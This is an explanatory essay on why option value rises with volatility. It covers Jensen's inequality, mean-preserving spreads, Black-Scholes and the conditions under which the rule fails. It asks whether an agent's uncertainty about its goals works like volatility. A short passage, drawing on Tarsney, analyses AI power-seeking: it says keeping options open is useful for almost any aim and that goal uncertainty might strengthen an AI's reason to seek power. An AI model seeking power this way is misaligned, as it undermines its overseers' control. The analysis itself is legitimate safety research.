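# Why option value rises with uncertainty, and whether an agent's goal uncertainty acts like volatility

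## What an option is and what it means to be unsure of one's goals

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, on or before a set date. *An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives nearly the same definition and adds that an option is a derivative, meaning that its value comes from that of another asset, such as a stock. The more uncertain the asset's price, the more the option is worth. Economists have since extended the idea of an option to choices without a contract, where someone can wait and decide later. This raises the question of whether an agent who is unsure what it will want in the future is in the same position as an option holder, so that doubt about its own goals makes it more valuable to keep many courses of action open.

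### A right without an obligation

A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. A put option is the matching right to sell. Krainer (1998), in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*, distinguishes European options, which the holder can use only on the set date, from American options, which the holder can use at any time up to it. European options are simpler and are enough for what follows.

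FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains in *Options* that the buyer of an option gets a right, and the seller accepts an obligation in exchange for a payment called the premium.

Suppose the strike is 100. The table shows the call's payoff at five possible asset prices, next to the payoff for someone who has promised to buy at 100 whatever the price.

| Asset price on the date | What the holder of the call does | Payoff of the call | Payoff of a promise to buy at 100 |
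|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | declines to buy | 0 | −30 |
| 90 | declines to buy | 0 | −10 |
| 100 | gains nothing either way | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | buys | 10 | 10 |
| 130 | buys | 30 | 30 |

The call pays max(S − K, 0), where S is the asset price on the date and K is the strike. The last two columns differ only at prices below 100. If the five prices are equally likely, the call pays 8 on average and the promise pays 0. The entire difference comes from the two rows in which the holder of the call declines to buy, avoiding losses of 30 and 10, a total of 40 over five prices.

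An option holder's profit is the payoff minus the premium paid for the option. Duffie (1997), in *Black, Merton, and Scholes*, works out the right premium in a minimal example. A stock costs 100 today and will cost either 102 or 98 tomorrow, so a call with a strike price of 100 will pay 2 or 0. A trader can get the same payoffs by borrowing 49 at zero interest, adding 1 of their own money, and buying half a share for 50. Tomorrow the half share will be worth 51 or 49, which leaves 2 or 0 after the trader repays the loan. The call must therefore also cost 1, since at any other price traders could buy the cheaper of the two packages and sell the other for a riskless profit. If the stock falls to 98, the holder loses the 1 paid for the call, even though the call's payoff can never be negative.

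### What volatility measures

Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns per unit of time. A return is a percentage gain or loss, and the standard deviation measures how far returns typically fall from their average. John Hull's *Options, Futures, and Other Derivatives*, a finance textbook, puts the volatility of a typical stock between 15% and 60% a year. A $50 stock with a volatility of 30% would move up or down by roughly $15 in an ordinary year. Over short periods the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so the figure for one week is 30% divided by the square root of 52, which is about 4%, or $2.

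Volatility has nothing to do with direction. A very volatile stock may have a high average return or a low one.

The same textbook also describes volatility as "a measure of our uncertainty about the returns". This conflates how much prices move with how little people know about them beforehand. With a stock the two occur together, since nobody knows next year's price. With goals they can be separate, because an agent may know exactly what it wants while everyone around it is guessing.

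Krainer explains that volatility raises the value of an option because the holder's losses are limited, so extra risk in the stock mostly adds to the holder's possible gains. The full argument uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem about the averages of curved functions.

### Options outside the exchange

Krainer's letter marked the award of the Nobel prize in economics to Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had worked out with Fischer Black how to price options. Much of the interest in their method lay outside the stock market. Krainer describes a firm considering a new factory that would lose money if built today. The firm can wait and build it if demand improves, so in effect it holds a call option on the factory. Näslund (1997), in his *Award ceremony speech* for the prize, made the same point about an investment that lets its owner switch between sources of energy. He said that the ability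 to switch is an option and that economists can now calculate its value.

In a lecture reported by MIT News, Merton gave the example of a film sequel. Shooting the sequel along with the first film is cheaper because the cast is already there, but if the first film fails, the studio has paid for a sequel that nobody wants. A studio that waits pays more per sequel but makes only the ones worth making. In his dictionary entry on options, Merton (2018) calls such cases "real" options and describes them as perhaps the most significant of the theory's more recent extensions. In an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, William Sharpe, another Nobel laureate in finance, thought the principles apply more broadly, to almost any situation where value depends at least partly on decisions that someone can make later.

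In all of these examples, the firm measures value in money. It knows that it wants more money but is unsure about demand, fuel prices, or the public's taste in films. An agent that may come to want something else needs a different measure of value.

### Utility, menus and commitments

An agent's goals are usually represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure which outcome will follow from a choice, the choice's expected utility is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its outcome's probability. An expected utility maximiser always picks an available action with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that assuming an agent maximises expected utility doesn't limit what it cares about, since a utility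 function can rank outcomes in any order. The assumption only describes how the agent gets from its goals to its choices.

A menu is the set of actions or outcomes from which an agent will choose later. A commitment is a choice of one item now, which is equivalent to holding a one-item menu. Option value is the expected value of holding a menu and choosing later, minus the value of the best commitment available now.

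For example, on Monday a diner has to arrange Friday's dinner at a restaurant. She can either order fish or lamb in advance, or book a table and order on the night. She does not know which dish she will want on Friday and thinks the two equally likely. The numbers are her utilities.

| Monday's decision | If she fancies fish on Friday | If she fancies lamb on Friday | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
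| Order fish now | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Order lamb now | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Book a table, choose on Friday | 10 | 6 | 8 |

If she orders in advance, her best choice is fish, with an expected utility of 6. The open menu has an expected utility of 8, so the option value is 2, and she should be willing to give up anything less than 2 units of utility to keep the choice open, for example by accepting a worse table. If she had known on Monday that she would want fish, the open menu and the advance order would both have been worth 10, and the option value would have been zero. Dean (2022) treats this as the standard case in the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*. Someone who will later pick the best item values a menu as much as its best item, and adding an item can never make the menu worse.

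The diner who does not know what she will be in the mood for on Friday strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people whose choices among menus follow this pattern and proved that such choices can look exactly like those of someone "uncertain about future tastes".

The call option fits the same definitions. Its buyer could instead have committed to buying at 100, which pays 0 on average over the five prices in the earlier table, or to never buying, which also pays 0. The call pays 8 on average, so its option value, before subtracting the premium, is 8.

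### The proposed parallel

An agent has flexible power when it can still bring about many different outcomes. Formally, it has a large menu of options. Tarsney, a philosopher writing about artificial agents, similarly defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. On his simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery that the other offers. Death ranks close to the bottom, because a dead agent's only option is to do nothing. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, ranks at the top.

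The comparison with finance then pairs the terms as follows.

| For the holder of a call | For an agent with a menu |
|---|---|
| Price of the asset on the date | Worth of each available outcome when the agent chooses |
| Strike | Worth of the best alternative, which the agent gives up by taking that outcome |
| Volatility | Uncertainty about what the outcomes will be worth |
| Call option | Flexible power |

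The diner's open menu can be treated as an order for fish together with a right to swap the fish for lamb. On a fish evening she doesn't use the right, so it is worth 0. On a lamb evening she swaps a dish worth 2 for one worth 6, so the right is worth 4. The average is 2, which is the option value from before. In general, the worth of a two-item menu on the night is the worth of one item plus max(worth of the other − worth of the first, 0), and the second term has the same form as the payoff of a call. The match is still imperfect, because a contract fixes the strike at 100 in advance, whereas the worth of the fish, which corresponds to the strike, also depends on the diner's mood.

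### Four things that "uncertainty about goals" can mean

The third row of that table hides an ambiguity, since people use the phrase "uncertainty about goals" for at least four situations.

- In goal uncertainty, the agent does not know which utility function it will act on, or should act on, when the time comes to choose, like the diner who cannot say on Monday what she will fancy on Friday.
- An agent that expects goal change knows what it wants today and foresees that different goals will replace these, like a lover of lamb who expects her new housemates to have made a vegetarian of her by the end of the week.
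- Observer's uncertainty belongs to an outsider, such as the friend who books the table and has no idea what the diner likes, although she herself has known for years.
- Uncertainty about means leaves the goal itself alone, as when the diner wants whichever dish is freshest and cannot tell which one that is.

Krainer's factory is a case of uncertainty about means, since the firm always wants profit and is unsure only whether the factory will bring it. Kreps's theorem describes a chooser who acts as if unsure of their goals. Tarsney studies observer's uncertainty. He treats an agent's utility function as a random draw, where the randomness represents what an outsider doesn't know about the agent. He assumes the agents themselves are certain that their utilities will not change.

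These differences are easy to miss in the mathematics. A theorist models both goal uncertainty and observer's uncertainty as a list of possible utility functions with a probability for each. The two lists may be identical, with no indication of whether the agent or the observer is unsure.

### Why the parallel matters

Merton told the bank UBS that options give their holders flexibility, and that "flexibility is the greatest value when you have uncertainty". If the same is true outside finance, any agent unsure of its future should value power more as its uncertainty grows. A student with no idea what career she will want should then pay more for a broad degree than a student with only slight doubts.

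The stakes are higher for artificial agents. Tarsney lists "keeping one's options open" among the goals that researchers have proposed as useful for almost any final aim, and he shows that an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position. If goal uncertainty acts like volatility, then of two otherwise identical agents, the one less sure of what it will want would give up more or take a larger risk. A designer who made an AI system less certain of its own goals would therefore also give it a stronger reason to seek power.

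## Why a wider spread of prices makes an option worth more

The comparison between goal uncertainty and volatility relies on the finding in finance that an option is worth more when the possible prices of its asset are further apart. If a call has a strike price of 100 and its asset is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, the call pays 0 or 10, an average of 5. If the asset is equally likely to end at 70 or 130, its average price is still 100, but the call pays 0 or 30, an average of 15.

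Moving to the wider pair raises the higher price by 20 and lowers the lower price by 20. The holder gains the full 20 in the good outcome but loses nothing when the lower price falls from 90 to 70, because they wouldn't use the option to buy at either of those market prices.

### Convex payoffs and Jensen's inequality

A payoff is convex if its graph lies on or below the straight line joining any two of its points. The call pays 0 at a price of 70 and 30 at a price of 130. The line joining those two points has a height of 15 at a price of 100, where the call pays 0. That height is also the average payoff when 70 and 130 are equally likely. The line joining the points at 90 and 110 has a height of only 5 at a price of 100, so the further apart the two prices are, the higher the line passes above the corner in the graph.

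Jensen's inequality, named after the mathematician Johan Jensen, extends this to any number of outcomes. If g is a convex function and X is a random quantity, then

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]),

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. With only two outcomes this is the definition of convexity over again, as Probability Course's *Jensen's Inequality* points out, and induction extends it to longer lists.

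A shorter proof, in Random's *Additional Properties*, uses a supporting line, which is a straight line that touches the graph at one point and lies on or below it everywhere else. A convex function has at least one supporting line at every point.

1. Let m be the average of X, and let a + bx be a supporting line at m. The line touches the graph there, so a + bm = g(m).
2. The line is never above the graph, so a + bX ≤ g(X) whatever value X takes.
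3. Take the average of both sides. The average of a straight line is its height at the average, so a + bm ≤ E[g(X)].
4. The left side equals g(m), which gives g(m) ≤ E[g(X)].

This applies to a call because its payoff, max(S − K, 0), is convex. The payoff is the higher of two lines, the horizontal line at 0 and the line S − K, so neither is ever above it. When the asset price S is below the strike K, the horizontal line touches the payoff and so supports it. When S is above K, the line S − K does the same. At the strike, both lines support the payoff, as does any line through that point with a slope between 0 and 1.

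The gap between the line with a slope of one half and the call's payoff is always half the distance between the price and the strike. If the average price equals the strike, this line averages zero, so the call's average payoff is half the average distance of the price from the strike. With a strike of 100, prices of 90 and 110 are both 10 away, which gives an average payoff of 5, and prices of 70 and 130 are both 30 away, which gives 15.

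Jensen's inequality allows the two sides to be equal. StatLect's *Jensen's inequality* proves that the left side is strictly larger if X varies and g is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches. A call's payoff graph consists of two straight stretches, so some spreads add nothing to its average payoff.

### Small spreads and the corner at the strike

For a smooth curve there is a simple estimate of how much a small spread adds:

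E[g(X)] ≈ g(m) + ½ × g″(m) × Var(X).

Here g″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope of the curve changes, and Var(X) is the variance, the average squared distance of X from its mean m. The estimate comes from replacing the curve near m with a parabola. The parabola has a term proportional to X − m, which averages to zero, and a term proportional to (X − m)², whose average is proportional to the variance. For g(x) = x² the estimate is exact. If X is equally likely to be 90 or 110, the average square is 10,100, which is 100² plus the variance of 100.

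The estimate fails for a call whose strike equals the average price. The slope of the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at the strike, so the payoff has no second derivative there and no parabola fits the corner. Doubling the spread also doubles the gain, even though it quadruples the variance. If the price is equally likely to end 1 above or 1 below the strike, the average payoff is 0.5, and if it is equally likely to end 2 above or 2 below, the average payoff is 1.

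Away from the strike the payoff is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and the estimated gain is zero. This is exactly right when there are only two possible prices and they are close enough to fall on the same side of the strike. It is very nearly right for a narrow bell-shaped distribution, which always leaves some chance of a price on the other side. Schachermayer and Teichmann (2007), in *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?*, show that in two standard pricing models the gain away from the strike vanishes faster than any power of the spread as the spread shrinks.

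### Mean-preserving spreads

Jensen's inequality compares a random price with a certain one. To compare 90 or 110 with 70 or 130, both of which are random, one needs a definition of "more spread out". Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered four ways in which a random amount Y might be riskier than another random amount X:

- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise.
- Every risk-averse person, meaning anyone with a concave utility function, prefers X to Y.
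- Y has more probability in its tails, with the average unchanged.
- Y has a larger variance.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the definitions of a wider spread based on noise, risk aversion and tails are equivalent. Variance gives a different ranking, and an asset with a larger variance can have a lower average call payoff at some strikes.

Rothschild and Stiglitz gave the name "mean-preserving spread" to a shift of probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails that leaves the average unchanged. Equivalently, it turns a random variable X into Y by adding noise that averages zero whatever value X takes. They compare X to a lottery ticket, and Y to the same ticket with each prize either kept or replaced by another ticket worth that prize on average.

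The move from 90 or 110 to 70 or 130 is a spread of this kind. We can produce it by replacing 90 with a lottery that gives 70 with probability 2/3 and 130 with probability 1/3, which averages 90, and replacing 110 with a lottery that gives 70 with probability 1/3 and 130 with probability 2/3, which averages 110. Overall, 70 and 130 each come up half the time. Lowering 90 to 70 and raising 110 to 130 directly wouldn't meet the condition, because the noise would always be −20 after a low price and +20 after a high one.

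Both steps raise the call's average payoff. At a price of 90 the call paid nothing, but it pays 10 on average under the lottery that replaces that price. At 110 it paid 10, and under the replacement lottery it pays 20 on average. The overall average payoff therefore rises from 5 to 15.

The same argument works for every convex payoff g. At any value x of X, the noise averages zero, so x plus noise averages x, and Jensen's inequality gives an average payoff of at least g(x). Averaging over all x gives E[g(Y)] ≥ E[g(X)], so a mean-preserving spread never lowers the average payoff of a convex claim. For a concave payoff the inequality reverses, which is why risk-averse people dislike the same spreads.

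Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof also uses an option payoff. One step relies on the function max(y − x, 0), which is the payoff of a put with a strike of y. Their condition on the tails is equivalent to X and Y having the same average and a put on Y paying at least as much on average as a put on X at every strike. Someone who knew the average payoff of every put could therefore tell whether one asset was a mean-preserving spread of another without looking at the distributions. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, later found an error in how the original paper constructed its spreads. They corrected it and showed that all of the paper's conclusions still hold.

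### Only prices on both sides of the strike matter

Suppose the asset will end at 150 or 170, and the strike is still 100. The call pays 50 or 70, which is 60 on average. If the asset will instead end at 140 or 180, the call pays 40 or 80, and the average is still 60. The holder buys in all four cases and never uses the right to decline, so the wider spread lowers one payoff by as much as it raises the other.

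Extra risk can also add nothing to a call's value when it changes only the probabilities of prices below the strike. Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, describes an asset trading at $40 and a call with a strike of $50. Prices between $38 and $42 become less likely, while prices between $10 and $15 or between $45 and $49 become more likely. The asset is riskier, but the call is worth no more because it pays zero at all of these prices.

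The next table shows how the gain depends on the strike when an asset that was certain to end at 100 becomes equally likely to end at 90 or 110.

| Strike | Payoff if the price is certain to be 100 | Average payoff if the price is 90 or 110 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 105 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

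The gain is largest at a strike of 100 and falls to zero at 90 and 110. Rasmusen's version of the theorem, which he credits to Merton, covers the general case. For an owner who cares only about the average payoff, a mean-preserving spread never lowers the value of a call or a put. It raises the value if the strike lies strictly between the lowest and highest prices whose probabilities the spread changes.

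The gains, plotted against the strike, form a triangle with a base of 20 and a height of 5. Its area is 50, half the variance of 100, which is where the half in the estimate for smooth curves comes from. A smooth convex payoff is equivalent to a straight line plus very small holdings of calls at every strike, with larger holdings where the curve bends more. A small spread raises the value of every call whose strike it straddles, and these gains add up to half the variance times the curvature. An ordinary call has all its curvature at one strike, so it gains a lot if the spread straddles that strike and nothing if it doesn't.

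### How large the effect is

The figures so far are average payoffs, but a market price could differ from these because investors may want compensation for bearing risk. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, found the price with an argument similar to Duffie's example of the stock and the loan. A trader can remove the risk by owning the stock, selling the right number of calls on it and continually adjusting that number. The combined position must then earn the interest rate. The resulting formula doesn't include the stock's expected return. The option's price is its average payoff, calculated as if the stock grew at the interest rate on average, then discounted at that same rate.

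Black and Scholes assumed a constant interest rate, constant volatility, no dividends and no trading costs. They also assumed that the price has a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve and the price never falls below zero. With an interest rate of zero, the average future price equals today's price, so raising the volatility spreads out the possible prices without changing their average.

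The formula is simplest for an at-the-money option, one whose strike equals the current price. Schachermayer and Teichmann give the value at zero interest as

C = S × [N(σ√T/2) − N(−σ√T/2)],

where S is the price today, σ is the volatility, T is the time in years, and N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. For an asset worth 100, a volatility of 20% and one year, this is 100 × (0.5398 − 0.4602), or about 7.97. At a volatility of 40% the call is worth 15.85.

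Multiplying 0.4 by the asset's price, its volatility and the square root of the time to expiry gives a quick estimate of the option's value. The table compares this estimate with the full calculation for one-year calls on an asset worth 100.

| Volatility | Value from the formula | Value from the 0.4 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.99 | 4 |
| 20% | 7.97 | 8 |
| 40% | 15.85 | 16 |
| 80% | 31.08 | 32 |
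| 160% | 57.63 | 64 |
| 300% | 86.64 | 120 |

The 0.4 comes from the half-distance result for a call struck at the average price. In a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, and half of that is 0.4, or more exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.3989. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier gave this formula in his 1900 thesis, which modelled prices with an ordinary bell curve. Schachermayer and Teichmann proved that his at-the-money price is never below the Black-Scholes price, and is too high by at most a fraction σ²T/12. For a one-year option at 60% volatility, which is high for a stock, that is 3%.

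At ordinary volatilities, a call's value rises with volatility in nearly a straight line, as Brenner and Subrahmanyam (1994) emphasise in *A Simple Approach to Option Valuation and Hedging in the Black-Scholes Model*. Many Wall Street traders use this approximation for rough calculations, according to *A Black-Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (2021). It breaks down at extreme volatilities because a call can never be worth more than the asset it gives the right to buy. Black and Scholes, citing Merton, note that the call's value keeps rising with volatility but levels off towards the stock price.

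Gundersen (2023), in *Estimating ATM Option Prices*, tried the rule on Apple stock, then trading at about $174.50. For a one-week call at 20% volatility, the rule gives 0.4 × 174.5 × 0.2 × 0.14, or about $1.95. A call with a strike of $175 last traded at $1.86. This checks the arithmetic more than the theory, because Gundersen used implied volatility, which is itself calculated from option prices.

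Because the rule uses the square root of time, an at-the-money option with four times as long to run is worth about twice as much. In *Small-Time Asymptotics of Option Prices and First Absolute Moments*, Muhle-Karbe and Nutz (2010) extended this result beyond the lognormal case to a much wider class of price processes whose average future price equals the current price. They found that the square root holds over short periods whenever part of the price's movement is continuous. Some processes that move only by jumps give a value proportional to time itself.

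Volatility has a larger proportional effect on a call's value when the strike is far above the current price. With the asset at 100 and the strike at 150, the Black-Scholes value of a one-year call is only about 0.19 at 20% volatility, because the price will rarely get that high. At 40% volatility, the call is worth about 3.93, roughly twenty times as much. The at-the-money call gains more in absolute terms, nearly 8, but its proportional increase is much smaller.

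A wider spread makes a call worth more because the call pays more when the stock ends above the strike. A finance textbook that Rasmusen quotes says instead that variance makes the stock more likely to end above the strike. But in the example, the chance of ending above 100 is one half both when the possible prices are 90 and 110 and when they are 70 and 130. In the Black-Scholes model, raising volatility from 20% to 40% even lowers the chance that the at-the-money call pays anything, from 46% to 42% under the probabilities the model uses for pricing. The average payoff when it does pay rises from about 17 to about 38.

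### Puts and forwards

A put pays max(K − S, 0), the call's payoff reflected about the strike. This payoff is convex for the same reason, so a mean-preserving spread can't lower its average either. With a strike of 100, the put pays 5 on average if the asset is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, and 15 if it is equally likely to end at 70 or 130.

Calls and puts with the same strike gain the same amount from a mean-preserving spread. At any price, the call's payoff minus the put's payoff is S − K, and the average of S − K depends only on the average price. With a strike of 105, for example, moving from the narrow pair of prices to the wide pair raises the call's average payoff from 2.5 to 12.5 and the put's from 7.5 to 17.5. Black and Scholes note that buying a call and selling a put gives the same returns as buying the stock partly with borrowed money.

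The promise to buy at 100 in the previous section is a forward contract. The buyer has to honour it, so the payoff is S − K at every price. The graph of this payoff is a straight line, so the average payoff depends only on the average price. A forward at 100 pays −10 or 10 on the narrow pair of prices and −30 or 30 on the wide pair, and both average to zero.

A call is therefore equivalent to a forward plus a put. Schachermayer and Teichmann find the same idea in Bachelier's work. Bachelier compared a speculator who buys a forward with a more cautious one who buys a call to limit the loss, and he treated the price of the put as the cost of insurance. A wider spread of prices adds nothing to the forward's value, so the call's entire gain comes from the put.

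That gain comes at the expense of whoever provides the insurance. Black and Scholes pointed out that shareholders of an indebted company in effect hold a call, because they can keep the company by repaying the lenders or let the lenders have it. Suppose the company owes 100 and its assets will be worth 90 or 110 when the debt falls due. The shareholders get 5 on average and the lenders get 95. If the managers switch to a riskier business whose assets will be worth 70 or 130, the shareholders' average rises to 15 and the lenders' falls to 85.

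## What has to be true for more risk to raise an option's value

The theorem that a mean-preserving spread never lowers a call's value goes back to Merton's *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973), which relied on restrictive assumptions about how the market prices uncertain payoffs. Later researchers found that the theorem can fail if investors care about more than an option's average payoff, and that people often apply it to changes in risk that it doesn't cover.

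### Investors value some outcomes more than others

Most investors have less money in a slump than in a boom, so they will pay more today for a dollar that arrives in a slump. An option that pays only in booms can therefore be cheap even if its average payoff is high. Jagannathan (1984) used an example in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* to show that Merton's result does not always hold. Rasmusen's explanation is that the option on the riskier asset may pay most when investors are already rich and value the money less.

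The table gives a small example of this kind, with an interest rate of zero and three equally likely states of the economy. The first row shows what investors pay today to receive 1 only if a given state occurs.

| | Slump | Normal year | Boom | Average | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price today of 1 paid only in this state | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 | | |
| Stock A | 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
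| Stock B | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 96.8 |
| Call on A, strike 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.8 |
| Call on B, strike 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6.67 | 2.4 |

Stocks A and B have the same current price, and B's possible future prices are a mean-preserving spread of A's. The call on B pays twice as much on average as the call on A, but it costs less because it pays only in a boom.

Jagannathan also found a condition that rules such cases out. The three prices in the first row add up to 1, so they can serve as "market probabilities" in place of the real chances. Bergman, Grundy and Wiener (1996) state the condition in *General Properties of Option Prices*. If two stocks have the same price today, and one is a mean-preserving spread of the other under the market probabilities, then calls on the riskier one are worth at least as much. Stock B doesn't meet this condition, since the market probability of its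 high price of 120 is only 0.12.

Merton's result does hold in the Black-Scholes model, as Jagannathan notes. In that model, switching to market probabilities changes the stock's average growth rate but not its volatility. A more volatile stock therefore also has a wider spread of future prices under the market probabilities.

### Why variance is the wrong measure

People often use variance to measure risk, but a call on an asset with higher variance can pay less on average. Suppose one asset is equally likely to end at 90 or 110. Its variance is 100, and a call on it with a strike of 100 pays 5 on average. A second asset ends at 100 with a probability of 98%, and at 0 or 200 with a probability of 1% each. Its average is also 100 and its variance is 200, but a call on it with a strike of 100 pays only 1 on average. If the strike is 150 instead, the call on the second asset pays 0.5 on average,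 while the call on the first never pays.

Neither asset is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The second has more probability far from the average, but also much more exactly at the average.

A call on the asset with the larger variance can even be worthless. In one of Rasmusen's examples, an asset worth 7 with 80% probability and 12 otherwise has an average value of 8 and a variance of 4. Another, worth 10 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise, has the same average but a variance of 16. A call with a strike of 11 pays 0.2 on average on the first asset and nothing on the second.

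*The Pitfalls in Inferring Risk from Financial Market Data* (Bliss, 2000) examines a rule of thumb in bank regulation, that shareholders prefer more risk because their shares resemble a call option on the bank's assets. In its example, two assets both cost 1 today. The call on the asset with the larger variance is worth more at a strike of 1 (0.365 against 0.330) but less at a strike of 2 (0.006 against 0.013).

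Replacing variance with a better number wouldn't solve the problem. Bliss's argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose some single measure of risk ranked calls correctly at every strike. Two assets with equal risk and the same price today would then have equally valuable calls at every strike.
2. The values of calls at every strike reveal the whole distribution of prices. For example, if prices are whole numbers, someone who buys a call at 99, sells two at 100 and buys one at 101 receives 1 if the price ends at exactly 100 and nothing otherwise. The cost of this package is the market probability of a price of 100.
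3. The two assets must therefore have identical distributions.

A single number can rank options only within a family of distributions where that number and the average determine the rest of the distribution. Lognormal distributions are such a family, which is why volatility works as a measure of risk in the Black-Scholes model. Bliss thinks the conditions for the general rule that more risk raises an option's value seldom hold in practice. He notes that even in the Black-Scholes model, the rule can fail for other kinds of contract, such as an option that lapses if the price falls to a set threshold.

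### When the value strictly rises

Merton's theorem shows only that an option's value doesn't fall as risk increases. Rasmusen considered this a weak claim, since option value also doesn't fall with irrelevant variables such as the local temperature. He wanted to know what kind of extra risk makes options on an asset strictly more valuable at every strike price. He proposed that this happens whenever the riskier asset's price distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other's and also has more probability at both the lowest and the highest prices.

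The copy of the paper on Rasmusen's website now has a note saying that "a number of my results in this paper are false" and referring readers to a correction by James Huang and Deyuan Zhang.

An example shows that Rasmusen's proposed condition is not enough. Suppose an asset is equally likely to end at 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 or 90. Move the probability at 20 equally to 10 and 30, and the probability at 80 equally to 70 and 90. The average is still 50, and both extremes are more likely. But a call with a strike of 50 pays 15 on average both before and after the change.

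The same example shows that the condition given in the previous section, that the strike lies between the lowest and highest prices whose probabilities change, isn't always sufficient. It guarantees that the option's value rises when there is a single shift of probability from the middle to the two sides, but not when several such shifts are combined, because one may happen entirely below the strike and another entirely above it.

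*Some new results on when extra risk strictly increases an option's value* (Huang and Zhang, 2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a mean-preserving spread to strictly raise an option's value. It gives another for changes in risk that raise the value of options with strikes inside some interval and leave all others unchanged.

When a spread is defined as added noise, it strictly raises a call's value if and only if the noise can move the price both above and below the strike from the same starting price. Otherwise the noise only moves each price along a straight stretch of the payoff, which adds no value. In the example, the noise moves 20 to 10 or 30 and 80 to 70 or 90, so it never crosses the strike of 50. A call with a strike of 25 does gain value, because the noise can move a price of 20 to 10 or 30.

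### The asset's present price must stay the same

Bliss compares options only on assets that have the same price today. Without this condition, the rule that more risk raises an option's value is false, because a call's value also depends on the asset's price, and news that raises risk often lowers that price.

Suppose a drug company's shares cost 100 and have a volatility of 20%. A one-year call with a strike of 100 is then worth 7.97, as in the earlier Black-Scholes table. A disappointing trial lowers the share price to 80 and raises the volatility to 30%. The call is now worth about 3.53, even though the shares are riskier. Volatility would have to rise to about 45% to bring the call back to its old value.

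The same problem appears in some mathematical models of price bubbles, where a stock's average future price, under the market probabilities, is below today's price even at zero interest. *Bubbles, Convexity and the Black–Scholes Equation* (Ekström and Tysk, 2009) discusses a model in which higher volatility widens this gap. For a stock that costs 1 today, the paper's formula gives an average price in one year of 0.95 if the volatility parameter is 0.5, and 0.68 if it is 1. A call with a strike close to zero is almost the same as the stock, so it also loses value as volatility rises. Ekström and Tysk prove that the usual rule still holds for convex payoffs with an upper limit, such as a put.

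### Convexity before the option expires

The examples so far compare possible prices on the final date, but the asset's price also moves before then. Suppose a stock becomes more volatile during the first month of a one-year option. At the end of that month, the holder has an option with eleven months left. The wider spread of possible stock prices at that point raises the option's value today only if the price of the eleven-month option is itself a convex function of the stock price. Ekström, Janson and Tysk (2005), in *Superreplication of Options on Several Underlying Assets*, call this convexity before maturity crucial to the rule that more volatility raises an option's value.

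With one asset, Bergman and colleagues proved that a convex payoff has a convex price at every earlier date if the asset's price moves continuously and its volatility depends only on the current price and the date. In their proof, two copies of the asset start at different prices and receive the same random shocks. If the copies meet, they move identically from then on, so they never cross.

This argument breaks down if prices can jump, or if volatility depends on past prices. Bergman and colleagues describe managers who will lose their jobs if the share price ends below a target and earn a bonus if it ends above. Near the deadline, managers with a low share price switch to risky projects, while those with a high share price switch to safe ones. A call with a strike above the final price under the safe projects then has value if the share price is low, but is worthless if it is high or zero.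 If extra risk just before the deadline moved the share price from the low level to either zero or the high level, the call would therefore become worthless.

With two assets, a claim with a convex payoff can have a value that isn't convex in the asset prices, even if both prices move continuously and the volatility of each depends only on its own price. Ekström and colleagues consider a claim with a convex payoff, the squared difference between two stock prices. In one version of their model, the stocks move independently, and the variance of each stock's price changes is proportional to the square root of its price. If both stocks have the same price x and a short time t remains before expiry, the claim is worth about 2t√x, which is concave in x.

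Replacing a certain price of 5 for both stocks with an even chance of 1 or 9 for both would lower the claim's value. The claim is worth about 4.47t if both prices are 5. It is worth about 2t if both are 1 and about 6t if both are 9, for an average of about 4t. The value falls because the payoff depends on how far apart the two prices end, and this risk moves them together while reducing, on average, how much they will later move apart.

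Ekström and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. They studied a large class of models with two or more assets, in which each asset's volatility depends only on the date and its own price and doesn't simply rise with that price. The only model in the class where every option with a convex payoff also has a convex value before expiry is the many-asset version of Black-Scholes, in which volatility doesn't depend on price. Some convex payoffs can still produce convex values in other models. For example, a sum of convex payoffs, one for each asset, does if the assets move independently.

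This result is relevant to menus because a menu's value is the highest of its options' uncertain values, and that maximum is a convex function of many quantities at once. If the agent learns all the values in one step just before choosing, only their final spread matters and the difficulty doesn't arise. If it learns in stages, and what it learns early affects how much remains uncertain, more uncertainty at an early stage could lower the menu's value.

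### A checklist for use outside finance

An agent choosing from a menu usually has no market prices for weighting outcomes. It doesn't need them if it measures outcomes in utility, because utilities already reflect how much a gain matters in each situation. The agent then uses its own probabilities instead of the market's. The strike becomes the switching point, where the agent is indifferent between the item it would otherwise take and the alternative.

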